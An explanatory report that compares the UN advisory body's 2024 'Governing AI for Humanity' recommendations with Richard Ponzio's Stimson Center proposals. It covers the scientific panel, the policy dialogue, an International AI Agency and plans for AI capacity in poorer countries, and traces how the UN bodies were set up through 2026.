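# Richard Ponzio's response to the UN advisory body report "Governing AI for Humanity"

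## What did the UN advisory body propose, and where did Ponzio respond?

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (AI) published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a plan for the international governance of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed the advisory body's 39 experts in 2023. The plan contains seven recommendations for new arrangements at the United Nations. The advisory body had published an interim version, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), in December 2023 under the same main title.

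Richard Ponzio directs the Global Governance, Justice and Security Program at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. His program had already published a plan centred on an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ponzio and the advisory body agreed that the UN should have a role in governing AI, but disagreed about how strong an institution that role required.

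Readers have to piece together Ponzio's response to the advisory body's final report from three reports, an interview and an op-ed, because no single Stimson paper appears to contain a point-by-point response. All three reports seem to predate the advisory body's final report.

### The advisory body and its mandate

Guterres first proposed such a group in 2020 in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a programme for the UN's digital work. He convened it for twelve months from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business, universities and civil society. They were selected from more than 2,000 nominations and served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of an employer or a state. UN Geneva's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*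 (2024) lists three members who briefed the press in Geneva in August 2024: Carme Artigas, co-chair and a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalization and AI; Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of the Saudi Shura Council; and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a university lecturer in Senegal.

The advisory body's mandate was to analyse and recommend. It could not create institutions itself, and any new one would need the agreement of the UN's member states.

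Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote the interim report in under two months, consulted for five, and finished the final report in under three. They met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore and held more than 40 working-group meetings, according to the timeline in the body's slide presentation, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its press release of 19 September 2024, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, lists consultations with more than 2,000 people, 18 "deep dives" on single issues, a survey of experts on AI risks, and over 250 written submissions from about 150 organizations and 100 individuals.

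The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI is a majority text. Members affirmed that they broadly agreed with it, and the body stated that none of them had to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from the text how many members would have preferred a stronger or weaker report.

### From principles and functions to seven recommendations

In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body identified a "global governance deficit". A few companies in a few states were developing AI and receiving most of its benefits, while many countries, especially in the Global South, had taken little part in discussions of how to govern it. The members acknowledged that the UN could not solve every problem, but argued for its role on the basis of its universal membership and norms that every member state had already accepted.

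They set out five guiding principles for any new institution:

- Governance should be inclusive, by and for the benefit of all.
- It must serve the public interest.
- It should develop in step with the governance of data and the promotion of data commons.
- It must be universal, networked and rooted in collaboration among many kinds of stakeholder.
- It should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

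The interim report also listed seven functions that international institutions would have to perform, but left open which institutions should perform them. The functions were to regularly assess where AI is heading; make national and regional rules work together; develop common standards and risk-management frameworks; help countries put AI to economic and social use; share talent, computing power, data and models across borders; monitor risks and coordinate the response to emergencies; and hold actors accountable to agreed norms. Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, agreed with this starting point in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024), calling it a key insight that one should first establish which functions governance performs and where the gaps lie.

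In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI turned the functions into proposals for bodies, a fund and a framework. It now divided the governance deficit into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To show the representation gap, it counted the countries that were party to seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. Only the seven G7 members were party to all of them, and 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.

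Kerry, working from a leaked draft, thought the count was weak support for a UN role. He argued that the G7 countries had moved first because AI had advanced furthest there, and that small groups of like-minded states can reach agreement faster than 193 governments. He added that the count misses looser kinds of participation, and that all UN member states took part in adopting UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which the advisory body had left out of its sample. This makes the count a weaker measure of which states have any voice, but it does less to explain why so few African states took part in negotiating the more specific commitments.

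The seven recommendations are these:

1. **An international scientific panel on AI**, whose independent experts would report on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain.
2. **A policy dialogue on AI governance**, a twice-yearly meeting of governments and other stakeholders alongside existing UN meetings.
3. **An AI standards exchange**, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify where new ones are needed.
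4. **A capacity development network**, to offer training, computing power and datasets to researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. **A global fund for AI**, to pay for what countries lack in capacity and to support local work on the development goals.
6. **A global AI data framework**, to settle common definitions and principles for the use and stewardship of data.
7. **An AI office in the UN Secretariat**, a small unit to support and coordinate the other six.

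Most of the interim functions correspond to a recommendation in this list. Assessment went to the panel, compatibility of rules to the dialogue, standards to the exchange, and the sharing of resources to the network, the fund and the data framework. The proposals for the harder functions are weaker. For incidents, the advisory body proposed that states share information voluntarily at the policy dialogue, and no recommendation creates a body with the power to hold a developer or a government to agreed norms. The final report discusses an international AI agency in a closing reflection but does not include it among the recommendations, although Ponzio's program had listed it first.

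### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus at the Summit of the Future in New York. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation among UN member states. Diplomats had negotiated it through several revisions over the preceding months, while the advisory body was still drafting its report, and some of the body's ideas entered the Compact before the final report was public. According to heise's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*, the draft Compact took up three of the seven recommendations: the panel, the dialogue and the fund. The panel and the dialogue have since become UN bodies.

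The recommendations had circulated since the summer. *UN Attempts AI Power Grab. The West Is Unhappy*, a hostile commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, reported that a version dated 7 July 2024 already contained all seven. Kerry published his critique of the leaked text on 29 August, two days after the Geneva briefing. Anyone following the subject closely in early September 2024 could therefore know the main points of the final report without having seen it, which matters for dating Ponzio's fullest text.

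### Ponzio's program and its work on UN reform

Ponzio's program took up AI late. Its stated aim is to make global and regional institutions more capable. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2024* (Ponzio, Yusuf and Larik, 2024) lists the program's publications, starting with *Confronting the Crisis of Global Governance*, the 2015 report of a commission on security, justice and governance. Next come *An Innovation Agenda for UN75* (2019), *UN 2.0* (2020) and several reports aimed at the Summit of the Future. The program works with a network of universities and institutes in several regions and publishes an annual series with the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. The State of Qatar helped fund the *Global Governance Innovation Report*.

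For a decade, the program's staff had looked at global problems, from climate to peacekeeping, and asked which UN body should exist or have more authority. That history led them to ask the same question about AI.

The program also held roundtables on AI governance while the advisory body was at work. Ponzio moderated one at the Paris Peace Forum on 11 November 2023, two weeks after the advisory body began, under a title close to that of the UN reports (Paris Peace Forum, *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity*, 2023). A second followed at the Doha Forum on 10 December. The third, at a UN civil society conference in Nairobi on 10 May 2024, dealt with a new coalition of organizations interested in AI governance. Members of that coalition contributed to consultations on setting up a scientific panel, which gave people close to the program a voice in the UN process, though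 no Stimson submission to the advisory body itself has come to light.

### What each Stimson text could have known

The first text is the *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*, which Ponzio wrote with Yusuf, Mallinson and Shahrukh. It appeared in September 2023, after the UN's August call for experts but a month before the advisory body was formed. In it, the program introduced its proposals for an International AI Agency and for an "Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel". The panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and the report recommended that the planned advisory body create it. A year later the advisory body proposed a scientific panel and cited the IPCC as one precedent, though it may well have reached the idea independently.

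Ponzio and colleagues next published the *Global Governance Innovation Report 2024* in June 2024, six months after the interim report came out and before the leaked draft of the final report surfaced. They wrote it to raise ambitions for the Summit of the Future, and it is mainly about the world economy. It covers AI in its discussion of trade, where it proposes widening the agency's mandate to include economic governance.

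The fullest treatment is the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*, by Ponzio, Yusuf, Kantaria and Skareng, dated September 2024. Several details indicate that it was written before the final report's release on the 19th. It calls the Compact "soon-to-be adopted" and quotes from Revision 3, though one endnote shows that the four had also seen Revision 4. The latest recorded access date for a web page is 3 September. The two endnotes citing the advisory body's work refer to the interim report. For the idea of an AI agency, Ponzio and his co-authors cite a Reuters story about Guterres's support for one in June 2023.

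They knew something of the draft, at least at second hand. Their endnotes cite Kerry's critique and a Politico article titled "Inside the United Nations' AI policy grab", but neither citation leads to a discussion of the seven recommendations. They cite Kerry to support a remark that an AI agency should avoid overreach, which is odd because he considers AI far from ripe for centralized governance. They come closest to a reply when they worry that "a small office in the UN Secretariat" might lack the capacity and authority of an agency. The phrase closely fits the AI office in the leaked draft, but they apply it to Guterres's 2023 remark and do not mention the draft.

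In the Stimson Center report, Ponzio and his co-authors directly appraise the advisory body's work only once. They wrote that it had taken "a first step" by outlining principles for AI governance, but that these principles did not apply widely to other digital or frontier technologies. They were also writing about biotechnology and green technology, and they feared that without common principles companies and countries would go "forum shopping", picking whichever set of rules suited them best. The advisory body did not provide such common principles, but Guterres had asked it only about AI. The criticism is mild, and it concerns the principles in the interim report, the version available to Ponzio and his co-authors at the time. Where the program's September 2024 text asks for more than the advisory body recommended, it sets out a rival proposal rather than a considered rejection of the final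 report's seven recommendations.

The Stimson report's list of abbreviations defines "HLAB" as the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a UN group that is separate from the AI advisory body and has a much broader subject. Praise for "HLAB" in the report often refers to that board.

Ponzio's first dated statement after the final report is a 2 October 2024 interview with the Brazilian news outlet Correio Sabiá, *AI raises concerns for its potential to change the 'nature of warfare'*. By then he could have read both the final report and the adopted Compact. He still called for a global agency for AI, which the advisory body had decided to leave out.

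In March 2025 the program published "Governing AI for the Future of Humanity", a brief whose title plainly echoes the UN reports. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo wrote it, and Ponzio was the project lead. The brief is good evidence of thinking within the program, but its arguments are not necessarily Ponzio's.

The last text is an op-ed that Ponzio wrote with Al-Kuwari, executive director of the Doha Forum, and published through the news agency Inter Press Service on 6 August 2025. They warned against a race in which a few large companies, backed by powerful countries, leave everyone worse off, and they urged governments to keep updating the tools of global governance. One sentence, on the mix of expertise and agility that good regulation requires, repeats the September 2024 report almost word for word. Twenty days later, the General Assembly adopted the resolution that formally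 established the scientific panel and the dialogue, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025).

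## Where did they agree and differ on the scientific panel and the policy dialogue?

The advisory body and Ponzio's program at Stimson both wanted the UN to create a panel of experts to assess AI for governments, and both cited the IPCC, the climate science panel, as a precedent. The advisory body wanted a free-standing panel whose findings would go to the policy dialogue, a regular meeting of governments. Ponzio's program instead wanted the panel inside its proposed International AI Agency, and wanted governments to use the dialogue to discuss that arrangement.

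### The advisory body's panel

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed that the scientific panel start with 30 to 50 experts from different disciplines and regions, who would volunteer their time and serve in a personal capacity. Governments could nominate candidates, and experts could nominate themselves. The panel would last three to five years at first, meeting mostly online and perhaps twice a year in person. A steering committee would draw up its research agenda. Staff from the proposed AI office and UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) would support the experts, who would reach their conclusions independently.

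The experts would mainly produce an annual report, in which they would also state where scientists agree and where they need more research. Every quarter they would publish a digest on areas where AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, and they could issue extra reports when new risks or gaps in governance appeared. They would mostly summarise other people's research. The advisory body thought this worth doing globally because the cost of computing had pushed much basic AI research into private companies, which knew far more about the technology than most governments did.

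The advisory body considered other precedents, such as the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, but concluded that none suited AI well enough to copy directly.

### The Stimson panel, 2023 to 2025

Ponzio and his co-authors had addressed the same problem a year earlier in the Stimson Center's 2023 *Future of International Cooperation Report*. They wrote that public authorities suffered from "knowledge asymmetry" and proposed an Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel to correct it. The panel's members would be leading research scientists, including some who had warned about the dangers of AI, and industry innovators, including owners of information infrastructure. They would write comprehensive reports and respond quickly to officials' technical questions. Ponzio and his co-authors thought the panel could also address technical questions about autonomous weapons.

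They modeled the panel on the IPCC, but it resembles the IPCC mostly in purpose. According to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, and each assessment round takes six to seven years. Ponzio and his co-authors mentioned none of these procedures, and a panel that answers officials' questions at short notice could hardly follow them.

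They suggested only that the advisory body's results "could include" the panel's technical set-up. In the Stimson Center's 2024 report, they later described this suggestion more firmly, as a recommendation that the advisory body should be given the task of building the panel.

By then Ponzio and his co-authors were calling the panel the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in line with the draft Global Digital Compact. The diplomats drafting the Compact wanted it to promote scientific understanding by assessing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. Ponzio and his co-authors also wanted it to make policymakers more aware of principles and regulations, and said its ultimate aim could be to "understand and address" the effects of digital technologies on social, economic, political and natural systems.

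Part of this was close to the advisory body's plan, which allowed the panel to report on gaps in governance. But addressing a technology's effects is different from assessing them, and Ponzio and his co-authors did not explain how a panel of scientists would address them. They may have expected the International AI Agency to act on the panel's findings, since they proposed to make the panel a subsidiary of the agency, which would also give it direct administrative support.

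Ponzio repeated the proposal in August 2025, while governments were negotiating the details of the actual panel. The president of the General Assembly had asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, to lead the negotiations. According to Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, their text already provided for 40 experts. Representatives of 123 member states had joined the consultations, and so had companies such as Google and Microsoft.

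In the Inter Press Service op-ed *Embracing the Innovation Imperative*, Ponzio, Mubarak Al-Kuwari and Mohamed Ali Chihi addressed these negotiations, calling the Compact's description of the panel "limited" and asking for the wider tasks from the 2024 report. They were more cautious about the agency, writing only that the panel "could function" as its subsidiary.

The op-ed came late in the negotiations. By 17 July the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), was in its fourth revision. That revision limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses of AI, which excluded the work on autonomous weapons that the Stimson program had wanted in 2023.

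### Does a scientific panel need a policy body?

Ponzio argues for placing the panel under an agency because otherwise nobody might be responsible for using its findings. He and his co-authors argued, in 2024 and again in the op-ed, that a scientific panel requires "an agile policy platform" as the main beneficiary of its analysis. An agency with permanent staff could put questions to the panel throughout the year, act on the answers and coordinate expertise on AI across the UN.

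The advisory body intended the policy dialogue to use the scientific panel's work. It compared the link between them to the one between the IPCC and the UN Climate Change Conference. This comparison overstates the dialogue's authority, because the climate conference is the governing body of a treaty and states negotiate commitments there. The advisory body proposed a meeting for exchanging views, with no treaty behind it, so Ponzio had identified a real weakness.

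The IPCC's history gives less support to his remedy. The General Assembly endorsed the panel in 1988, four years before governments adopted the UN climate convention. The IPCC has never been a subsidiary of the convention's bodies, which use its findings, yet it has influenced climate policy for decades. A scientific panel needs a body ready to act on its work, but that body does not have to run the panel.

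There are also reasons to keep the two apart. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says every such panel has to strike a balance, because governments ignore experts who seem remote from their concerns, but too much government involvement damages the experts' credibility. The IPCC gives governments and scientists separate roles, and the scientists keep control of the evidence.

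The Stimson plan also creates a potential conflict of interest. The agency would monitor and report on safeguards in the AI industry, so it would matter more if the risks looked serious, and it would supervise the panel that assessed those risks. A company or government that disliked a finding could cite this conflict to question it. Ponzio and his co-authors proposed no protection against this, such as a separate budget or an independent appointments process.

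The same question divided North and South in the UN negotiations. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. According to Council on Foreign Relations fellow Oweke, northern governments strongly opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with the industry seats in the 2023 Stimson plan.

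Governments also limited the UN itself to administrative and logistical help, partly because UN bodies were competing with one another for mandates and shrinking donor funds. Oweke was a party to these disputes, and his account may be one-sided. Still, if northern governments would not accept even the loose link that developing countries wanted, a panel under a UN agency had little chance.

### The policy dialogue and the 118 countries

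The twice-yearly policy dialogue would take place alongside UN events in New York, Geneva and cities in the Global South. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute in another.

The participants would exchange information on serious AI incidents, share good practice, try to make national rules compatible and discuss the panel's reports. The advisory body rejected global governance of every aspect of AI as "impossible and undesirable". It hoped regular talks among states that disagree would build lines of communication for a crisis and eventually lead to new norms.

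The best-known evidence for such a meeting was the count of 118 countries outside all seven of the initiatives in the advisory body's sample. The seven were:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
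- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- a ministerial statement from the Seoul AI summit (2024)

The advisory body did not count a country as taking part just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. It also left out regional agreements. Besides the African states, the 118 included 44 of the 54 countries in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. Another 21 had joined only one initiative.

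The sample of seven initiatives exaggerates the gap between the most involved countries and the rest. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could have taken part in all of them. The finding that 118 countries took part in none is more reliable, since joining just one would have taken a country out of that group. The advisory body acknowledged that the initiatives were not always comparable and that some were open to new adherents, but it doubted that countries joining one by one would produce fair representation quickly enough.

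Ponzio cited the finding in his interview with Correio Sabiá on 2 October 2024. This was one of his few direct references to the final report. He said that, according to the advisory body, 118 countries were "not participating in any international forum". He added that at least seven forums had "emerged overnight" and that seven countries "dominate this space".

All three statements go further than the advisory body did. The 118 countries take part in the UN's own work on AI and may belong to regional forums, neither of which the advisory body counted. Two of the seven initiatives date from 2019. The advisory body complained that a few countries and companies make most of the decisions, but its count measured participation, which is weaker than dominance.

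The August 2025 op-ed is worded more carefully. Ponzio and his co-authors wrote that 118 UN member states, mainly from the Global South, did not belong to any of "the current seven major international AI governance initiatives". Their wording still presents a sample as the complete set, and it omits that the advisory body had excluded UN initiatives. They also described the Global Dialogue as a way to engage those 118 states, although it is open to all 193 member states.

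The advisory body used the figure of 118 countries to argue that every country should have a place in the same discussion. Ponzio wanted it to support more than that, and in the interview he called for "serious governance structures" that would go beyond the Compact and avoid the mistakes made in setting up the Security Council in 1945. The figure supports his case for inclusion but not his case for authority, because a universal forum with no powers would bring in the 118 countries just as well as an agency would.

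His program nevertheless saw a use for the dialogue. In the 2024 report, Ponzio and his co-authors proposed that governments make the idea of a panel working under an International AI Agency a key item on its agenda. The dialogue would have no powers itself, but governments could use it to discuss creating a stronger institution. This was compatible with the plan of the advisory body, which suggested in a footnote that participants could debate any "hardening" of global AI governance, such as prohibitions.

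### What governments created

UN member states created the scientific panel and the policy dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025, in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). They synthesise and analyse existing research and serve three-year terms, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. The table compares the two bodies with the two plans.

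| | Advisory body's plan | Stimson program's plan | What governments created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30–50 experts | Scientists and people from industry, number not given | 40 experts |
| Publications | Annual report, quarterly digests, extra reports | Reports and quick answers to officials | Annual report and thematic briefs |
| Support for the panel | Proposed AI office and UN agencies | Proposed International AI Agency | A working group of UN agencies |
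| Main user of the findings | Policy dialogue, twice a year | International AI Agency | Global Dialogue, once a year |

The panel is close to what the advisory body recommended. The main loss is that the dialogue meets half as often as the body proposed. Governments also declined to let the UN's existing digital office act as the panel's secretariat, although the advisory body had wanted an AI office to support the experts. They adopted neither of the Stimson program's distinctive ideas, the parent agency and the seats for industry. However, Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies.

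Guterres announced at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the scientific panel was complete (United Nations in India, 2026). Its members first met in New York on 3 March and published their first report on 1 July. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the experts warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

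Four months is very fast for a body of this kind, and both the advisory body and Ponzio had asked for speed, but it leaves less time for review. The IPCC's long cycles allow outsiders to review drafts extensively, and the UN panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Oweke also criticises the General Assembly for not specifying how the panel should settle its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

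The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the panel's report came out, and lasted two days. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN convened all 193 member states. The dialogue took place in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit, much as the advisory body had suggested. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September.

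In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij credits the Dialogue's first round with testing the format and finding areas of broad agreement. The protection of children was a recurring theme. De Mooij also sees a built-in difficulty, because the presence of every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder for participants to agree on anything specific. The next co-chairs are to work towards common understandings on priority areas at a second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

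This timetable gives some support to Ponzio's concern about who will use the panel's findings. Delegates had less than a week to read the report before a two-day meeting, and the next session is ten months later. The panel's co-chairs voiced a similar worry before the Geneva meeting, when Kawamori interviewed them for the UN News article *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Bengio said the world lacks the right national and international tools for governing AI, and Ressa asked whether the UN's member states would act.

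An agency could have worked on the report between sessions, but creating one would have been much harder. After adopting the Compact, governments took eleven months to agree on a panel and a yearly meeting, neither of which can bind them.

In the August 2025 op-ed, Ponzio's latest known comment on the two bodies, he and his co-authors urged governments to create new institutions that build on agreements such as the Compact.

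## How would each plan bring AI to poorer countries?

The advisory body and the Stimson program both treated unequal access to AI as a problem of governance as well as development aid. The advisory body counted 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives and argued that countries need some capacity of their own before they can adapt AI to local needs or join international work on it. Ponzio and his co-authors warned in 2024 that a few countries might dominate both AI innovation and AI rulemaking.

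The advisory body proposed a training network and a fund, so that people in poorer countries could build and adapt AI themselves. The Stimson program instead proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership with leading developers that would obtain or develop AI systems and distribute them.

### What poorer countries lack

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI focused on skilled people, computing power and data. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. The advisory body acknowledged that this ranking is a rough guide, because most such clusters lack the graphics processing units (GPUs) that advanced AI requires. It also cited a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a language model. Owning the GPUs would have cost far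 less than renting them from a cloud provider.

In August 2024 about 70 experts rated 13 possible barriers to using AI in lower-income countries on a scale of one to five. They rated poor technological and communications infrastructure highest, at 4.46, followed by access to computing power, at 4.44. Access to existing AI models came eighth, at 3.93. The gaps are small and the ratings are only opinions, but they support a plan that builds local capacity over one that mainly delivers models. The experts rated the lack of international governance and standards lowest.

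### The network and the fund

The capacity development network would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with one or two in each region of the world. Researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems could get trainers, computing time and training data from these centres. They could also test their systems in controlled settings called "sandboxes". Students, young researchers and officials could take online courses, and a fellowship programme would place promising people in universities or technology companies.

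The advisory body suggested that the centres share machines by time slot, because computing capacity sometimes lies idle. This "distributed-CERN", named after the European particle physics laboratory, would avoid concentrating all the hardware in one place. The proposed AI office would help broker access. Engineers would first have to make different kinds of hardware work together and keep time free for urgent jobs such as weather forecasts.

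The global fund for AI would help countries that still could not get what they needed. Public and private donors would give money, or contribute computing time, models, datasets and training at below-market cost. Part of this would go through the network. The fund would pay for:

- shared computing power for training AI models and for fine-tuning them, which means adapting an existing model with extra data
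- sandboxes and tools for testing whether a system is safe
- datasets and research for the Sustainable Development Goals, especially where companies have no commercial reason to compile the data
- a repository of models and datasets that anyone working on those goals could use.

Governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would have seats on the fund's board. The scientific panel could advise it, and the fund would independently monitor the results of its spending.

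The advisory body set itself a limited goal, to "put a floor under the AI divide". It did not promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to acquire. It wrote that a "relatively modest fund" could pay for enough shared computing to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. Users would pay reasonable fees towards the running costs. The advisory body gave no total for the fund, so it is hard to judge how many countries the money would reach.

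### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ponzio and his co-authors at the Stimson Center were concerned that the most advanced AI is expensive and that intellectual property rights restrict access to it. They called for an international public-private partnership, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which the proposed International AI Agency would monitor and support. The Collaborative would pool resources from UN member states and international development programs, acquire AI systems from leading public and private labs or develop its own, and distribute them. Its staff would work with local businesses, non-governmental organizations and recipient governments to find out what people needed and what kept them from using the technology.

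Ponzio and his co-authors took inspiration from Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for lower-income countries, and from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The advisory body also cited both as sources of lessons for its own fund. Their approach suits medicines better than software, because a vaccine works in much the same way everywhere, while an AI system can fail in an unfamiliar language and needs maintenance for as long as people use it.

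The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and does not include a budget, a governing board or rules for choosing recipients. Ponzio and his co-authors did not compare it with the advisory body's network or fund, and Stimson is not known to have published an assessment of either by name.

### An illustration: an AI tool for rural clinics

As an example that comes from neither plan, suppose the health ministry of a low-income country wants an AI tool for its rural clinics. A nurse would describe a patient's symptoms in a local language, and the tool would suggest what to check and when to send the patient to hospital.

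Under the advisory body's plan, a local team would build the tool. Some members would take the network's courses, which would combine AI with fields such as public health. The team would fine-tune an open-source model on shared computers, using medical guidance and clinic records in the local language. Data might be the hardest part, because about half of the leading health datasets come from a dozen organizations, all but two of them in North America. The fund could pay for the missing data, and the team could test the tool in a sandbox before nurses relied on it.

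The ministry would end up with people who understood the tool and could repair it. But it might wait years for the tool, because the plan makes nobody responsible for delivering a finished product. A fund that pays only for small and medium-sized models could also leave nurses with a weaker tool than those in rich countries.

Under the Stimson plan, the ministry would take its request to the collaborative, whose staff would consult the ministry and local firms, obtain a suitable system from a leading lab and help put it into use. The clinics could have a more capable tool without waiting for the country to train its own developers. Ponzio and his co-authors wanted the collaborative to share knowledge and gave the agency a role in capacity-building, but they specified no courses, computing centres or datasets. They also did not say who would pay for the system once the first grant ran out.

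The ministry would need to test the tool locally in either case. In a November 2026 brief on capacity-building, the UN's scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles (reported in allAfrica, 2026). The advisory body planned for this by including testing tools in its fund. The collaborative could offer the same help, but Ponzio and his co-authors did not mention it.

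Neither plan would connect the clinics to electricity and the internet. The advisory body said both were essential and supported calls to invest in them, but it left them off the list of things its fund would pay for. Ponzio and his co-authors wanted the collaborative to "overcome usage barriers" but didn't specify which ones.

### Would recipients depend on their suppliers?

A health service that gets its AI from one developer depends on that company's prices, updates and willingness to keep supplying it. The Stimson report described a version of this problem elsewhere, citing research by the International Association of Privacy Professionals which found that over 70 percent of organizations rely at least somewhat on AI from third parties. The report argued that this reliance spreads responsibility for safety across so many parties that the technology becomes harder to govern.

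They did not apply the point to the collaborative, but their plan partly addresses it. The agency would oversee the partnership, recipient governments would help define their needs, and the collaborative could develop its own systems. A large pooled buyer could also bargain for better terms than a single poor country. However, the plan does not guarantee prices or continued access, and it gives recipients no right to modify the systems they receive.

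Ponzio and his co-authors asked for more in other fields than for AI. For green technology, they proposed a facility that would collect licences from patent holders and pass them on to developing countries at subsidised rates. They added that such transfers are "futile without the accompanying co-creation of capacities and knowledge", and called for regional innovation hubs and university exchanges. These hubs and exchanges are close to what the advisory body proposed for AI. By the same reasoning, the Frontier AI Collaborative would need licensing terms and something like the advisory body's training network.

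The advisory body argued that wider access to the means of developing and testing AI would help reduce the power of a few technology companies. A local team with its own copy of an open-source model can keep using it even if the original developer loses interest. But the plan would still leave poorer countries partly dependent on companies, because it also counts on them to donate computing time and models, and they can stop donating.

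At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. The switch would help against a dangerous system, but it would be hard to use in the clinics because nurses would lose their tool unless the ministry had another one ready.

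### The network and the fund since 2024

The network's members launched it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the first Global Dialogue, as the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Fudan University, which hosts a founding member, gives the most detailed account in *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). After almost two years of preparation, the network had members from 19 countries and organizations. Institutions from 12 countries and the African Union signed the cooperation framework at the launch. Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Senegal were among the countries represented, and Germany was the only G7 member. On 17 July Guterres said more than 20 countries had nominated centres, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

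Members plan to develop joint courses, widen access to open computing and data, and exchange researchers. These plans closely follow the advisory body's proposal, although no figure was found for the computing power on offer.

China has a prominent part in the network. The centre at Fudan University prepared the launch with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries, and it led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules. According to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian called at the ceremony for more concrete cooperation on training and on applying the technology. If Chinese institutions end up supplying much of the teaching and computing power, members could come to depend on China instead of on a single company.

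The fund has made less progress. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the initiatives Guterres announced at the Global Dialogue in July. He also called there for more public investment in AI, which Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported under a heading that called public funding "a rounding error". Eleven days later he still promised to present recommendations for the fund "soon". In late November the UN's news service described the fund only as a proposal of his. No pledge from a government or a company has come to light.

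Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit also urged public and private funders to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two years earlier, the advisory body had proposed that its fund pay for much the same shared computing.

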